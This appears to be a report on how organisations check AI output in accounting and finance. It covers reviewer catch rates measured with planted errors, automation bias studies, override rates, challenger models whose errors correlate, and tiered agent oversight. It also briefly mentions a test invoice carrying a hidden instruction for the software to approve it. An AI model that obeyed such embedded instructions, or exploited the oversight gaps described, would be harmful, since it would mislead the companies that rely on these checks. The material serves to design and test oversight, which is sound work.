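The example assumes that reviewers catch 80% of errors. A company can measure its own reviewers' catch rate by putting known wrong matches in the queue and counting how many the reviewers find. Ordinary review records can't provide this rate because they don't include the errors reviewers missed.

If reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted errors, their estimated detection rate is 80%, but with so few planted errors the true rate could plausibly be from 67% to 89% (a 95% confidence interval). At those rates, they would miss about 17 to 50 of the 150 errors in the 1,000 doubtful items. If they catch 160 of 200 planted errors, the range narrows to between 74% and 85%.

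The planted errors have to resemble real ones. A $5,000 receipt matched to a $9,000 invoice is easy to spot, but one matched to the wrong $5,000 invoice is much harder. If the company plants only the easy kind, it will overestimate how many errors its reviewers catch. It can take examples from past errors that reached the accounts, since reviewers missed those. Reviewers may know that the company plants errors but shouldn't be able to tell which items contain them. Somebody outside the review team should keep a list of the planted errors and remove them all before the items post to the accounts.

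Planted errors can also show whether a second reviewer is independent, though this takes many more planted errors. Suppose the first reviewer misses 10 of 50 planted errors and the second catches 3 of those 10. The second reviewer's estimated catch rate for errors the first missed is 30%, with a plausible range of about 11% to 60%. That range includes the break-even rate of 53%, so the company still can't tell whether to keep the second reviewer. With 250 planted errors, the first reviewer would miss about 50. If the second caught 15 of these, the range would be about 19% to 44%. This is entirely below the break-even rate, so the company could confidently use his time elsewhere.

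### Keeping enough time for each item

A threshold determines how many items people review, so raising it without adding staff leaves less time for each one. Suppose a manager raises the threshold from 0.90 to 0.98. The same 83 hours now have to cover 4,000 items, which leaves 75 seconds for each instead of five minutes. The queue contains 210 errors instead of 150, so reviewers have to catch at least 57% of them to match the 120 they caught before. If hurried reviewers catch only half, the stricter threshold lets more errors through.

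To work out how many reviewers it needs, the company multiplies the number of items by the minutes each one takes, then divides by the minutes one reviewer has available. A reviewer who can spend six hours a day on the queue for 20 days a month has 120 hours. The 1,000 doubtful items take about five minutes each, or 83 hours in total, so one reviewer is enough on average.

However, items rarely arrive evenly. Suppose that 400 of the 1,000 arrive in the last two working days of the month and the accounts must close on time. Those items need 33 hours of review, but one reviewer has only 12 hours, or 1.8 minutes per item. The company needs three reviewers on those two days, even though one can handle the average month.

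If a company doesn't have enough staff time to review every item, it should decide beforehand which items may wait. It might review the largest first and hold the rest as unmatched, with a note in the accounts, until someone has five minutes to review each one. The software should not post an item because its time in the queue has run out.

Emett and colleagues recommend tracking the size of exception queues and how long items take to clear. A reviewer can meet a target for clearing items quickly by approving everything immediately, so the company should also track the minutes spent on each item and the share of planted errors that reviewers catch. If the queue clears faster in December than in November with the same staff and more items, the manager should find out why.

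### Changing the threshold

Suppose a payables manager lowers the threshold four times in a year to shorten the queue, from 0.90 to 0.82 in steps of 0.02. Each change lets another 100 items a month post without review, of which 5%, 7%, 9% and 11% respectively are wrong. Reviewers would have caught 80% of these errors, so the four changes let through about 4, 6, 7 and 9 more errors a month.

Together, the threshold changes save 33 hours of review but raise the number of errors left from 106 to about 132. The abandoned review caught one error every 1.3 hours, a much better use of time than reviewing the middle group would be. A company can prevent such threshold creep by comparing each proposed threshold with both the current one and the one it originally tested.

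Emett and colleagues list a "threshold register" among the records for automated reconciliation but don't specify its contents. A useful entry would include the original and current thresholds, the number of items the change affects, their measured error rate, the hours saved, and the approvers' names. As with a move to a lower tier, several people should approve the change, including one who gains nothing from the time saved.

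The sample taken after a change should come from the items the change affects. After the first change, the software posts 19,100 items without review, and only 100 of them are newly exempt. A random sample of 299 from all 19,100 would include one or two of the newly exempt items, too few to assess the change. Checking all 100 takes about eight hours.

### Retesting after a model update

When a vendor updates the model, a score of 0.90 may no longer mean what it did. Suppose that after an update the number of items below 0.90 falls from 1,000 to 500. The new version may be better at matching, or it may assign higher scores to the same wrong matches. The review queue gets shorter in both cases, so the company can't tell from its length which has happened.

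A company can test an update before it goes live by running the old and new versions on a set of past items for which staff have established the right match. It then compares the error rates at each level of confidence and resets the threshold using the new figures. The set should include both recent and older items, with realistic numbers of scans and other difficult documents. In an example from Emett and colleagues, a supply chain team responds to a vendor's update by checking the new demand forecasts against recent results, adjusting the thresholds for exceptions if necessary, and giving its planners refresher training.

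The past items can't show how the new version handles next month's documents, so the company also needs a fresh sample from live work. If it has been building up 2,995 clean items over ten months, it has to start counting again, because the earlier items are evidence about the old version. Until it has enough new ones, it can have people review the items that the old version would have sent to them. In the example, these are the 1,000 that used to score below 0.90, and the company can identify them by running the old version alongside the new one. If the vendor has withdrawn the old version, the nearest substitute is to raise the threshold temporarily, which will require extra reviewers.

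## Do human reviewers catch the machine's errors?

People catch many of a machine's errors when they have the evidence, time and skill to check its work, but miss many when they lack any of these. They also change some correct answers. The calculations in the previous section assumed that reviewers catch 80% of errors, but research doesn't support any single figure for reviewers in general. All four tiers depend on how many errors reviewers actually catch, including Tier 1, where people check only a sample.

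### The early experiments

Psychologists studied the problem in aviation long before generative AI. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, gave 80 students a simulated flying task that included watching a set of gauges. Some students had an automated aid that usually, but not always, pointed out events that needed a response. When the aid failed to point out an event, students using it missed the event about 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students without the aid. When the aid made a recommendation that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

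Researchers distinguish errors of omission from errors of commission, as *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains. A clerk makes an error of omission if she overlooks a duplicate invoice because the software didn't flag it. She makes an error of commission if she approves a wrong match that the software suggested.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in another four. Five of those nine used paid online workers, who judged matters such as whether a criminal would reoffend and had no stake in the answer or knowledge of the subject. The evidence was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks like those in their own jobs. Studies of professionals are therefore a better guide to how reviewers at a company will behave.

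### Accountants and auditors

Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT analysed hundreds of thousands of accounting entries from 79 small and mid-sized firms and surveyed 277 accountants. The firms used software that suggests a category for each transaction and gives a confidence score. Accountants who used AI finalised their monthly accounts 7.5 days sooner and kept more detailed records. But they tended to follow the software's suggestions even when the confidence score was low, according to MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive*.

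Murray (2025) reports in *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the “Boring” Stuff* that senior accountants stepped in when the software's confidence dropped, while junior staff were more likely to accept even the outputs it had flagged as uncertain. This is a problem for Tier 2, which relies on people to decide the doubtful items. Sending a low-scoring transaction to a junior clerk gains the company nothing if the clerk accepts the suggestion anyway. The study doesn't establish how many wrong entries got through, and its data come from customers of one software company.

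Experienced reviewers can also trust AI too little. The Illinois CPA Society (2026) described an experiment in which experienced auditors discounted high-quality advice from specialists because it relied on AI. The researchers think the auditors took such advice as a sign that their own expertise was becoming obsolete.

Financial managers reacted differently in an experiment that the Wisconsin School of Business describes, in which they had to settle the value of a patent after an auditor challenged it. Managers whose companies used AI accepted a value nearly 20% closer to the auditor's figure when the audit evidence came from an AI system than when it came from a person. Neither experiment suggests that professionals respond only to the quality of the evidence.

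### Court reviewers with AI advice

A court can give a default judgment when the defendant never responds, which is common in debt collection. At the Los Angeles Superior Court, staff spend an average of four minutes checking whether each of these cases meets more than a dozen legal requirements.

Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, built a tool that recommends whether each requirement is satisfied and quotes the passages in the case file that support its answer. They trained 66 law students for 80 minutes, then randomly assigned them to review cases with or without the tool. Each student reviewed 12 real cases and had up to ten minutes per case.

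Students with the tool were correct 5.3 percentage points more often, averaged across requirements, and took 26% less time. The table shows how many defective filings students found, calculated from the study's detection rates. The other two requirements had no defects.

| Requirement | Defects | Found without AI | Found with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and whether the claim came in time | 32 | 29 | 31 |
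| Debtor's address | 19 | 13 | 12 |
| Amount requested is consistent with the original complaint | 18 | 11 | 17 |
| Balance of the debt | 14 | 11 | 12 |
| Record of who has owned the debt | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 89 | 67 | 75 |

Students found 75% of the defects without the tool and 84% with it. Three-quarters of that improvement came from one requirement. Much of the gain in accuracy came from fewer false alarms. For the date of last payment, for example, false alarms fell from about 42 to about 23.

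These defects were in the creditors' documents, so the table doesn't measure how many of the AI's own mistakes the students caught. Worledge and colleagues report that the students caught most of those mistakes. But on nearly every requirement, some students followed a wrong recommendation in cases that unaided students got right.

Court staff work under harder conditions than the students, who had more time and an explicit checklist, which the court's standard procedure lacks. The tool was also accurate by itself, from 87% to 98% depending on the requirement. On the consistency of the amounts, the tool alone was right 93% of the time, while the students who used it were right only 91% of the time.

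### Bias in hiring and lending

A reviewer may have to catch a pattern of unfair decisions as well as single mistakes. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, tested this in 2023 with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of applicants, all real people. They earned money according to how well one of the applicants they had chosen added numbers or how much that applicant repaid.

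One group decided alone. Another had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. A third had advice from a "generic" AI that took both into account and favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned this third group that relying on its advice might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Those who decided alone slightly favoured women. This preference disappeared among those who used the fair AI, while those who used the generic one discriminated against women. Neither the warning nor their freedom to disagree with the AI prevented this discrimination.

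Yet these reviewers often overrode the AI. Even when it graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by following it. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the main problem was algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. The AI still influenced enough decisions to change who got the jobs and loans. The experiment used small payments and artificial tasks, so a bank's loan officers might behave differently.

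Recruiters did better in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026). On its measure of gender fairness, where a higher score is better, the AI's recommendations scored 0.699 at most. The candidates recruiters selected from those recommendations scored 0.791, so the review removed part of the bias. Recruiters who searched for candidates without recommendations scored 0.813.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. A reviewer who is less accurate than the system can therefore introduce more errors than she removes.

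### Why reviewers miss errors

Seeing an answer first can pull a reviewer's judgement towards it, an effect called anchoring. The controller in the earlier example calculated $850,000 from the warehouse list and then saw that the tool's estimate of $640,000 was too low. If she had started with $640,000, she might have looked for reasons why it was right and stopped when she found one. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people who judge answers after seeing the output of an AI they know is usually right, and concludes that it is hard to give such people useful help.

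Vigilance falls when errors are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search cluttered images for tools, a task similar to screening baggage. The searchers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when only one in a hundred did. If invoice reviewers behaved the same way, and better software reduced the number of wrong matches from 100 in 1,000 to 10, the reviewers would miss 3 errors instead of 16. The company would be better off, but the reviewers would catch 70% of the errors instead of 84%.

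Reviewers' beliefs about the software's accuracy also affect how much they check. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this in a simulation where the reviewers appear to have been language models rather than people. When the instructions put the error rate at 3% but the true rate was 30%, reviewers checked no sources in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs reached the client with a wrong figure. When the instructions gave the true rate, every reviewer checked and no wrong figure reached the client. People may react less strongly, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that their early experiences with a system strongly shape how they use it later. For example, a clerk whose first 200 matches are all correct may check the next 200 less carefully.

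Automating much of an audit might also reduce auditors' motivation and, as a result, the quality of their judgement. Holmstrom and Peters, in *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors’ Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, have proposed two experiments to test this.

Lack of time is a simpler cause. Worledge and colleagues sampled 92 requests for default judgment from the Los Angeles court. The court had rejected none of them, although six had defects serious enough to require rejection. The research assistants who found those defects spent 14 minutes per case, while the court's staff spent about four. The assistants also had detailed written guidelines, so time may not explain the whole difference.

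The reviewer misses other errors because she lacks the information to spot them. She may see only the extracted field and not the contract, or the warning sign may be in a system she can't open. She may also never learn how her past decisions turned out, so she can't tell which kinds of errors she usually misses. In follow-up interviews, participants in the study by Gaudeul and colleagues complained that they got no feedback on whether they or the AI had been right.

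Even a reviewer who suspects an error may not correct it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggested labels. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. A company may want a written reason for every override, but if a clerk can approve with one click and must write a paragraph to reject, the extra work discourages her from rejecting. The company could reduce the imbalance by also asking her to record what she checked when she approves.

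Loyalty to their employer is another reason. The professionals Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed thought their job was to represent their employer's interests, and they were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

### Three approvals at Citibank

Several of these causes were present in one of the most expensive mistakes in banking, although it involved no AI. In August 2020, Citibank was handling a loan for the cosmetics company Revlon and meant to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest. It also accidentally sent them about $894 million of its own money, enough to repay the whole loan.

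According to the New York federal court's 2021 judgment, to pay the interest, staff had to enter the transaction in the bank's software as if Revlon were repaying the loan, and direct the principal to an internal account so that it wouldn't leave the bank. Keeping the principal in the bank required changes to three fields, but the contractor who set up the payment changed only one.

Citibank's procedure required three people to approve the payment: the contractor who entered it, a second contractor who checked it, and a senior manager. All three believed that the one field was enough. The software showed a warning that funds would leave the bank, but not the amount. They expected this warning because they intended to send interest out of the bank.

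Staff noticed the error the next day. Some lenders returned the money, but others kept about $500 million. The court ruled in favour of the lenders that kept it, but an appeals court reversed that decision in 2022.

The case shows that extra approvers add little if they share the same mistaken belief and look at the same screen. A reviewer who compared the total leaving the bank with the $7.8 million due would probably have stopped the payment. The same failure could happen if three people approve a payment after reading the same AI-written summary.

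But the case can't show how people respond to an AI's recommendation, because staff had set up the payment and nobody was deferring to a model. It also can't show how often three-person approval fails, since the payments that such approvals stopped didn't end up in court.

### Green's objection

Ben Green's *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 policies that require some form of human oversight and argues that the requirements themselves can do harm.

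He starts from evidence that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them, and argues that requiring oversight therefore provides a false sense of security. A government can adopt a flawed or controversial algorithm by promising that an official will catch the errors, without settling whether it should use the algorithm at all. When the algorithm harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who approved the result, even though they chose the tool and the official had little chance of noticing the fault.

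The bank in the earlier example of the nurse fits this description. If the nurse complains, the bank can point to the signature of an analyst who had no power to grant the loan.

Rather than have governments simply remove the reviewers, Green wants an agency to justify its use of an algorithm in advance and to produce evidence that people can oversee it as proposed. The public or its representatives should then be able to review the case before the agency goes ahead. This reverses the burden of proof, since agencies now usually assume that oversight works until something goes wrong. Walter (2023), writing about the EU AI Act while it was still a proposal, similarly argued that nobody should rely on human oversight if tests show that it fails to prevent harm or increases it.

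The evidence is arguably less bleak than Green's argument requires. The law students caught most of the AI's mistakes, and the recruiters made its recommendations fairer. The German research institute HIIG considers human judgement indispensable in lending, particularly in ambiguous cases. But these findings apply to particular tasks and reviewers, so an agency still needs to test its own arrangement, as Green asks.

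### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when a government takes people out of the process. From 2015, the government used tax records to look for people who had been overpaid welfare. Recipients reported their income every two weeks, but the tax office held annual figures, so the scheme divided the annual income evenly across the year and compared the result with what people had reported.

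Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits in the second half, when she correctly reported no income. Her earnings average A$1,000 per two-week period over the whole year. She would therefore appear to have hidden A$1,000 each time she reported nothing, and to owe the government money.

Before Robodebt, an officer would normally have investigated the discrepancy, for instance by asking the employer for pay records. Robodebt largely removed this step and left recipients to prove that they didn't owe the money, sometimes with payslips from years before. The government stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019. In 2021 the Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. In 2023 a royal commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

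An officer who asked for the woman's pay records would have seen that she owed nothing, so the case supports keeping people in such decisions. It also supports Green, because the averaging method was wrong and had no legal basis, and an officer told to treat the average as proof would have approved the same debt. The government needed to abandon the method, and adding a signature to each letter would only have made the method look more respectable.

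The Robodebt software followed a fixed rule and did what its designers intended, so the case is evidence about unchecked automation in general, not about the mistakes that generative AI makes.

### Conditions for effective oversight

Gaube and colleagues accept that badly designed oversight can turn reviewers into scapegoats. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, they set out five preconditions for effective oversight, three for noticing a problem and two for acting on it. The last column of the table is an interpretation of how these preconditions apply to the Citibank payment.

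| Precondition | Question | At Citibank |
|---|---|---|
| Information is available | Can reviewers see the signs of a problem in time? | Partly: the warning left out the amount |
| Reviewers detect it | Do they notice those signs? | No: they didn't notice the two unchanged fields |
| Reviewers interpret it correctly | Do they understand what the signs mean? | No: they thought one field was enough |
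| Reviewers are able to act | Do they have the authority, skill and willingness to intervene? | Partly: the manager could refuse, but the team misunderstood the software |
| Intervention is feasible | Is there an effective step they can take at reasonable cost? | Yes: they could have stopped the payment before it left |

The first row is mostly a design problem. A screen that showed "Total leaving the bank: $902 million" might have prevented the loss without extra reviewers.

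Gaube and colleagues also distinguish three levels of success, each more demanding than the last: people take over when the system fails, they detect its individual errors, or they and the system together do better than either could alone. A company should decide which level it expects, because a reviewer who can take over during a breakdown may still be poor at finding one wrong match in a thousand.

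The researchers tried their framework on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, it revealed that each of two overseers might leave a problem to the other. These exercises show that the framework can help people find weaknesses in a plan, but not whether reviewers who meet all five conditions catch more errors.

### Which remedies have evidence?

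Several experiments have tested having people make their own judgment before they see the machine's answer. This is one form of cognitive forcing, a group of techniques that make people think before they accept a suggestion. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three of these techniques with ordinary explanations of the AI's advice. The 199 participants followed wrong advice less often under cognitive forcing, but they still followed some of it. They gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best.

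More recent evidence is weaker. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) had people check AI-written plans and drafts, some with planted errors. Most differences in over-reliance between the techniques were not statistically significant, and participants generally did worse on the drafts with errors than on those without. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) warns that compulsory checks can become a formality, or make people more attached to a wrong first answer. A company might therefore reserve the technique for material estimates, where the time it takes is easier to justify.

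**Showing sources** is well supported for tasks where finding the evidence is the slow part. In the court study, accuracy improved most on three requirements that made students search through many pages. *Trusting the Tool* cites research that explains why: explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. If the AI explains why a supplier raised its price, a link to the relevant line of the contract makes the explanation easier to check, but a persuasive paragraph doesn't.

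However, Worledge and colleagues compared students who had advice with citations to students who had no advice. No group had advice without citations, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the citations. Citations also help less with omissions, as in COSO's contract case.

**Planted errors** can improve vigilance as well as measure it. Airport security systems insert images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real bags to keep screeners alert. In a later series of experiments, Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that most remedies for people's tendency to miss rare targets failed. But people did better at finding rare targets after short periods of practice in which targets were common and they learned at once whether they had been right. A payables team could try ten minutes of such practice with old invoices before each session, though it is unknown whether the benefit carries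 over from images to invoices.

The case for rotating reviewers is mostly indirect. In the 1940s Norman Mackworth found that people watching for rare signals, as radar operators do, began to miss more of them within half an hour. This is a reason to keep review sessions short, but it doesn't prove that rotation improves the checking of AI output.

Rotating people between reviewing and doing the work by hand may also help them keep skills they might otherwise lose. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28% before the introduction to 22% afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the fall. Having clerks redo some reconciliations by hand, as COSO's guidance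 suggests, gives them practice as well as testing the software.

Many organisations recommend tracking override rates. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends showing decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. This is sensible, but the experiment with 1,411 professionals that led to the recommendation did not test it.

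### What an override rate can mean

An override rate is the share of the machine's outputs that reviewers change. It depends on how often the machine is wrong (*e*), what share of its errors reviewers correct (*d*), and what share of its right answers they change by mistake (*f*).

Override rate = *e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

Very different situations can produce the same rate. In each of these invented cases, reviewers change 20 of 1,000 outputs, or 2%:

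| | Machine's errors | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Errors at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good software, careful reviewers | 25 | 20 | 0 | 5 |
| Poor software, inattentive reviewers | 100 | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| Very good software, distrustful reviewers | 10 | 5 | 15 | 20 |

A manager who sees only the 2% can't tell whether the company has 5 wrong entries or 80. In the third case, the company would do better without the reviewers, since the software alone would leave only 10 errors.

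To distinguish these cases, the company has to measure *e*, *d* and *f* separately. It can estimate *e* from a random sample and *d* from planted errors, as in the previous section. To estimate *f*, it can have someone other than the original reviewer check a sample of the overrides. In the court study, when unaided students decided that a case failed the requirement on the date of last payment, they were right only 41% of the time, so *f* can be substantial.

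Comparing reviewers also helps if the company assigns items to them at random. If one clerk changes 0.2% of matches while her colleagues change between 2% and 3%, the quality of the software can't explain the difference, because they all get the same mix. She may be inattentive, or her colleagues may be changing matches that were right. Checking 50 matches she approved and 50 that they changed would help show which is happening.

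*Unequal Uncertainty* describes a lender whose model tentatively predicts that an applicant will repay, but a loan officer overrules it and refuses her. If officers do this more often to applicants from a particular group, the review adds discrimination that the model alone would not have produced. A bank should therefore count overrides that grant a loan separately from those that refuse one, and compare both across groups of applicants.

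Setting reviewers a target for overrides would be a mistake. A clerk who has to change 3% of matches can meet the target by changing correct ones, which would make the override rate an even worse measure of whether she catches errors.

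## How much of the reviewing can software do?

Software can do much of the repetitive checking, particularly where a test or rule can establish the right answer. Where errors spread in seconds, only software is fast enough to stop them. But software checks often fail on the same items as the software they check. People also still have to decide what counts as an error and investigate what the checks find.

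In COSO's 2026 guidance, Emett and colleagues list four alternatives to human review: performance testing, comparison across models, monitoring by data analytics, and third-party validation. In June 2026 FEI, one of COSO's sponsors, released a framework on AI in financial reporting, written by controllers and chief accounting officers of large public companies. That framework includes the first three methods but not third-party validation. Companies can use the methods alone or together, with or without human review.

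FEI's *AI Is In Your Financial Processes. Are Your Internal Controls Ready?* explains that the people who oversee an AI system often can't inspect the logic behind an output, but they can test whether the output is right. Testing outputs works well for matching invoices but less well for a credit-loss estimate, because nobody will know the correct figure for months.

### Testing, monitoring and outside validation

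In performance testing, the company runs the system on items whose right answers it already knows and counts the mistakes. Emett and colleagues suggest including unusual cases. A test set for invoice matching might contain credit notes, two suppliers with almost the same name, and an invoice with a hidden instruction for the software to approve it.

Generative AI's answers vary from run to run, so one run per item is not enough. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on audit work, reports results over eight independent runs.

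Performance tests are good at finding consistent weaknesses, such as poor reading of scans, and at showing whether an update has made the system worse. They miss problems that nobody thought to test for. In COSO's example of a supplier that switched to quarterly billing, a test on old invoices would have found nothing unless somebody had foreseen the switch.

Data analytics software monitors live work by examining all the outputs for unusual patterns and alerting someone when a figure leaves its normal range. Emett and colleagues describe a company that used generative AI to combine shipping data from several carriers. When one carrier changed its data format, fuel surcharges disappeared from the cost reports. The company then added a nightly check that compares the expected fields with those received.

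Monitoring of this kind can find a missing column that a person reading individual records would overlook. But it will miss a single $3,000 overcharge, which is too small to change the pattern. It will also miss an error that has been there since launch. If the tool has always put delivery charges in the wrong account, this month's figures will look like last month's. The monitoring software can also go wrong, so Emett and colleagues recommend recalibrating it on a schedule and comparing its past alerts with what happened.

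In third-party validation, an independent organisation reviews or certifies the system. Emett and colleagues recommend it especially for high-risk uses and for AI supplied by vendors. Outside specialists may find faults that the company's staff lack the skill to find or would rather not report. However, they examine one version of the system at one time, perhaps without seeing the company's own documents, and the vendor may update the system a week later. Deloitte argues that generative AI requires a move from such point-in-time assurance to continuous monitoring.

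### When two models agree

A company can have a second, "challenger" model do the same task without seeing the first model's answer. Software compares the answers and sends any differences to a person. This exposes errors that only one model makes, but nobody gets an alert if both give the same wrong answer.

COSO and FEI both say that the second model should be independent, but their definitions don't explain how to establish this. Buying the second model from another company is not enough to make it independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had AI models choose the better of two answers in cases where the right choice was known. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right 91% to 93% of the time. But their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that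 the models always err together. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent models would have.

Suppose the chair-buying company's model decides whether each of 1,000 invoices matches its order, and gets 80 wrong. The table applies the study's averages to three possible challengers. Each model answers only yes or no, so two models that are both wrong about an invoice always agree.

| Challenger | Its own errors | First model's errors it exposes | False alarms |
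|---|---|---|---|
| Equally accurate and fully independent | 80 | 74 | 74 |
| Equally accurate, with a correlation of 0.56 | 80 | 32 | 32 |
| Much less accurate, with a correlation of 0.07 | 340 | 44 | 304 |

The second challenger misses 48 of the 80 errors. It disagrees with the first model only 64 times, compared with 148 for the independent challenger, so a manager who tracks disagreements might conclude that the system is working unusually well.

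The third row represents the study's small, freely available models, which were right only 66% of the time but made errors that had little in common with those of the leading models. Such a model would expose 12 more errors than the second challenger. At five minutes per disagreement, reviewing all the disagreements would take a person 24 hours longer, or about two hours for each extra error.

Adding more models helps less than one might expect. If *k* models have an average error correlation of *r*, they provide about as much information as this number of independent ones:

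*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven developers on whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between the models was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent models would almost never all be wrong together. Answers were scored against the majority view of 100 people, who sometimes disagreed among themselves, so some of the models' shared errors may be defensible readings.

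Results are similar for questions with firmer answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

Better models may not solve the problem. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had errors that coincided more often.

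Some evidence also favours comparing models. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) tested ways to choose among 12 candidate answers to each of 30 competition mathematics problems. Taking the most common of the 12 answers, all from one model, was right 36.7% of the time. Choosing the answer on which four models from different developers agreed most was right 56.7% of the time, the highest score possible with those candidates. The four models never all agreed on a wrong answer to these problems, but they did on 3% of graduate-level science questions and on 14.3% of questions in a test with ten options per question.

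When there are many possible wrong answers, two models are less likely to make the same mistake, so their agreement is stronger evidence. Two models that each calculate a rebate of $18,437.20 from a long contract are probably right. Agreement is much weaker evidence when both assign a purchase to "office supplies" from a list of six categories.

### Making the second check different

One way to avoid shared errors is to compare the AI with a fixed rule instead of another AI, which COSO's definition of multi-model validation allows. *FinVerBench* (2026) tested a rule-based checker on financial statements containing errors. The checker found all 738 errors that made one statement inconsistent with another, because its rules covered those links. It missed about 47% of errors overall, mostly because it had no rule for them or lacked the necessary figures. A company could use rules to check everything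 they cover and use AI or people for the rest.

Combining different methods of checking may also help. *Theoria* (2026) compared a verifier that works through the steps of an argument with two AI models that judge the answer as a whole. The verifier and the models were about equally precise but failed on largely different problems. Accepting an answer only if the verifier and one of the models agreed raised precision to 95% or 96%, but it left more than half the problems undecided, and a company would send those to a person.

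The second check also needs its own evidence, as the controller's review of the June estimate did. Auditors who reviewed the agents' work in *FinancialAuditBench* found that some agents had confirmed customers' debts from a report the client had prepared instead of from a bank statement.

The evidence is less clear on how much a different model adds by itself. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs and documents. A fresh review by the model that wrote them, combined with a review by another company's model, found 56.7% of the errors, while two fresh reviews by the original model found 42.7%. But two reviews by the other model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from the other model being a better reviewer. Song also excluded one set of reviews because their origin was uncertain. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve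 LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found no gain in independence from using a checker from another model family. The largest gain came from pairing a model that tended to withhold a verdict with one that tended to give one.

A company should therefore measure the challenger's independence on the company's own work, as it would a second human reviewer's. If the challenger repeats 120 of 200 known errors by the first model, comparing the two models' outputs can expose at most 40% of similar errors, regardless of what the vendors say about their models.

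### Software reviewers that call for help

Software reviewers can also form a hierarchy. In *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) built one for medical questions, modelled on how nurses refer cases to physicians and physicians refer them to specialists.

One program decides which kinds of expertise a case needs, and another assigns AI agents to three levels. Each agent records the case's risk, its own confidence, its reasons, and whether the case should go to a higher level. A single agent's request can escalate a case, but the next level may reject the request and return the case with comments. A final agent reads all the opinions and gives the answer.

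The system can also request a clinician, and often did so even when the agents were more than 90% confident, typically because they rated the risk as high or critical. COSO's reconciliation agent similarly refers policy exceptions to a person, however confident it is.

The system did better than the alternatives on four of five safety tests, by up to 8.2%. Removing the first level's agents did the most damage, and putting the strongest models there worked almost as well as using them at every level. If a company instead saves its best model for difficult cases, those that the first level doesn't identify as difficult may never reach it.

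These results leave plenty of work for people. On one test of prompts designed to provoke unsafe medical answers, another AI model judged only 64.6% of the system's replies appropriate, compared with 60.6% for the next-best method. In a separate study, feedback from clinicians raised the system's accuracy in medical triage from 40% to 60%.

The researchers acknowledge that their agents were general-purpose models told to act as nurses or specialists, and that benchmarks are simpler than clinical practice. In the main comparison, one underlying model played all the roles. Given the evidence on shared errors, a "specialist" may well make the same mistakes as the "nurse" that referred the case.

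### Knight Capital and the limits of speed

Stock trades, like card payments, can happen too fast for a person to approve each one. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, a technician had failed to copy new software to one of the eight servers that sent customers' orders to the stock exchanges. Old code on that server kept sending orders without registering that the customers' orders were already filled. While processing 212 customer orders, Knight made about 4 million trades, or nearly 1,500 a second.

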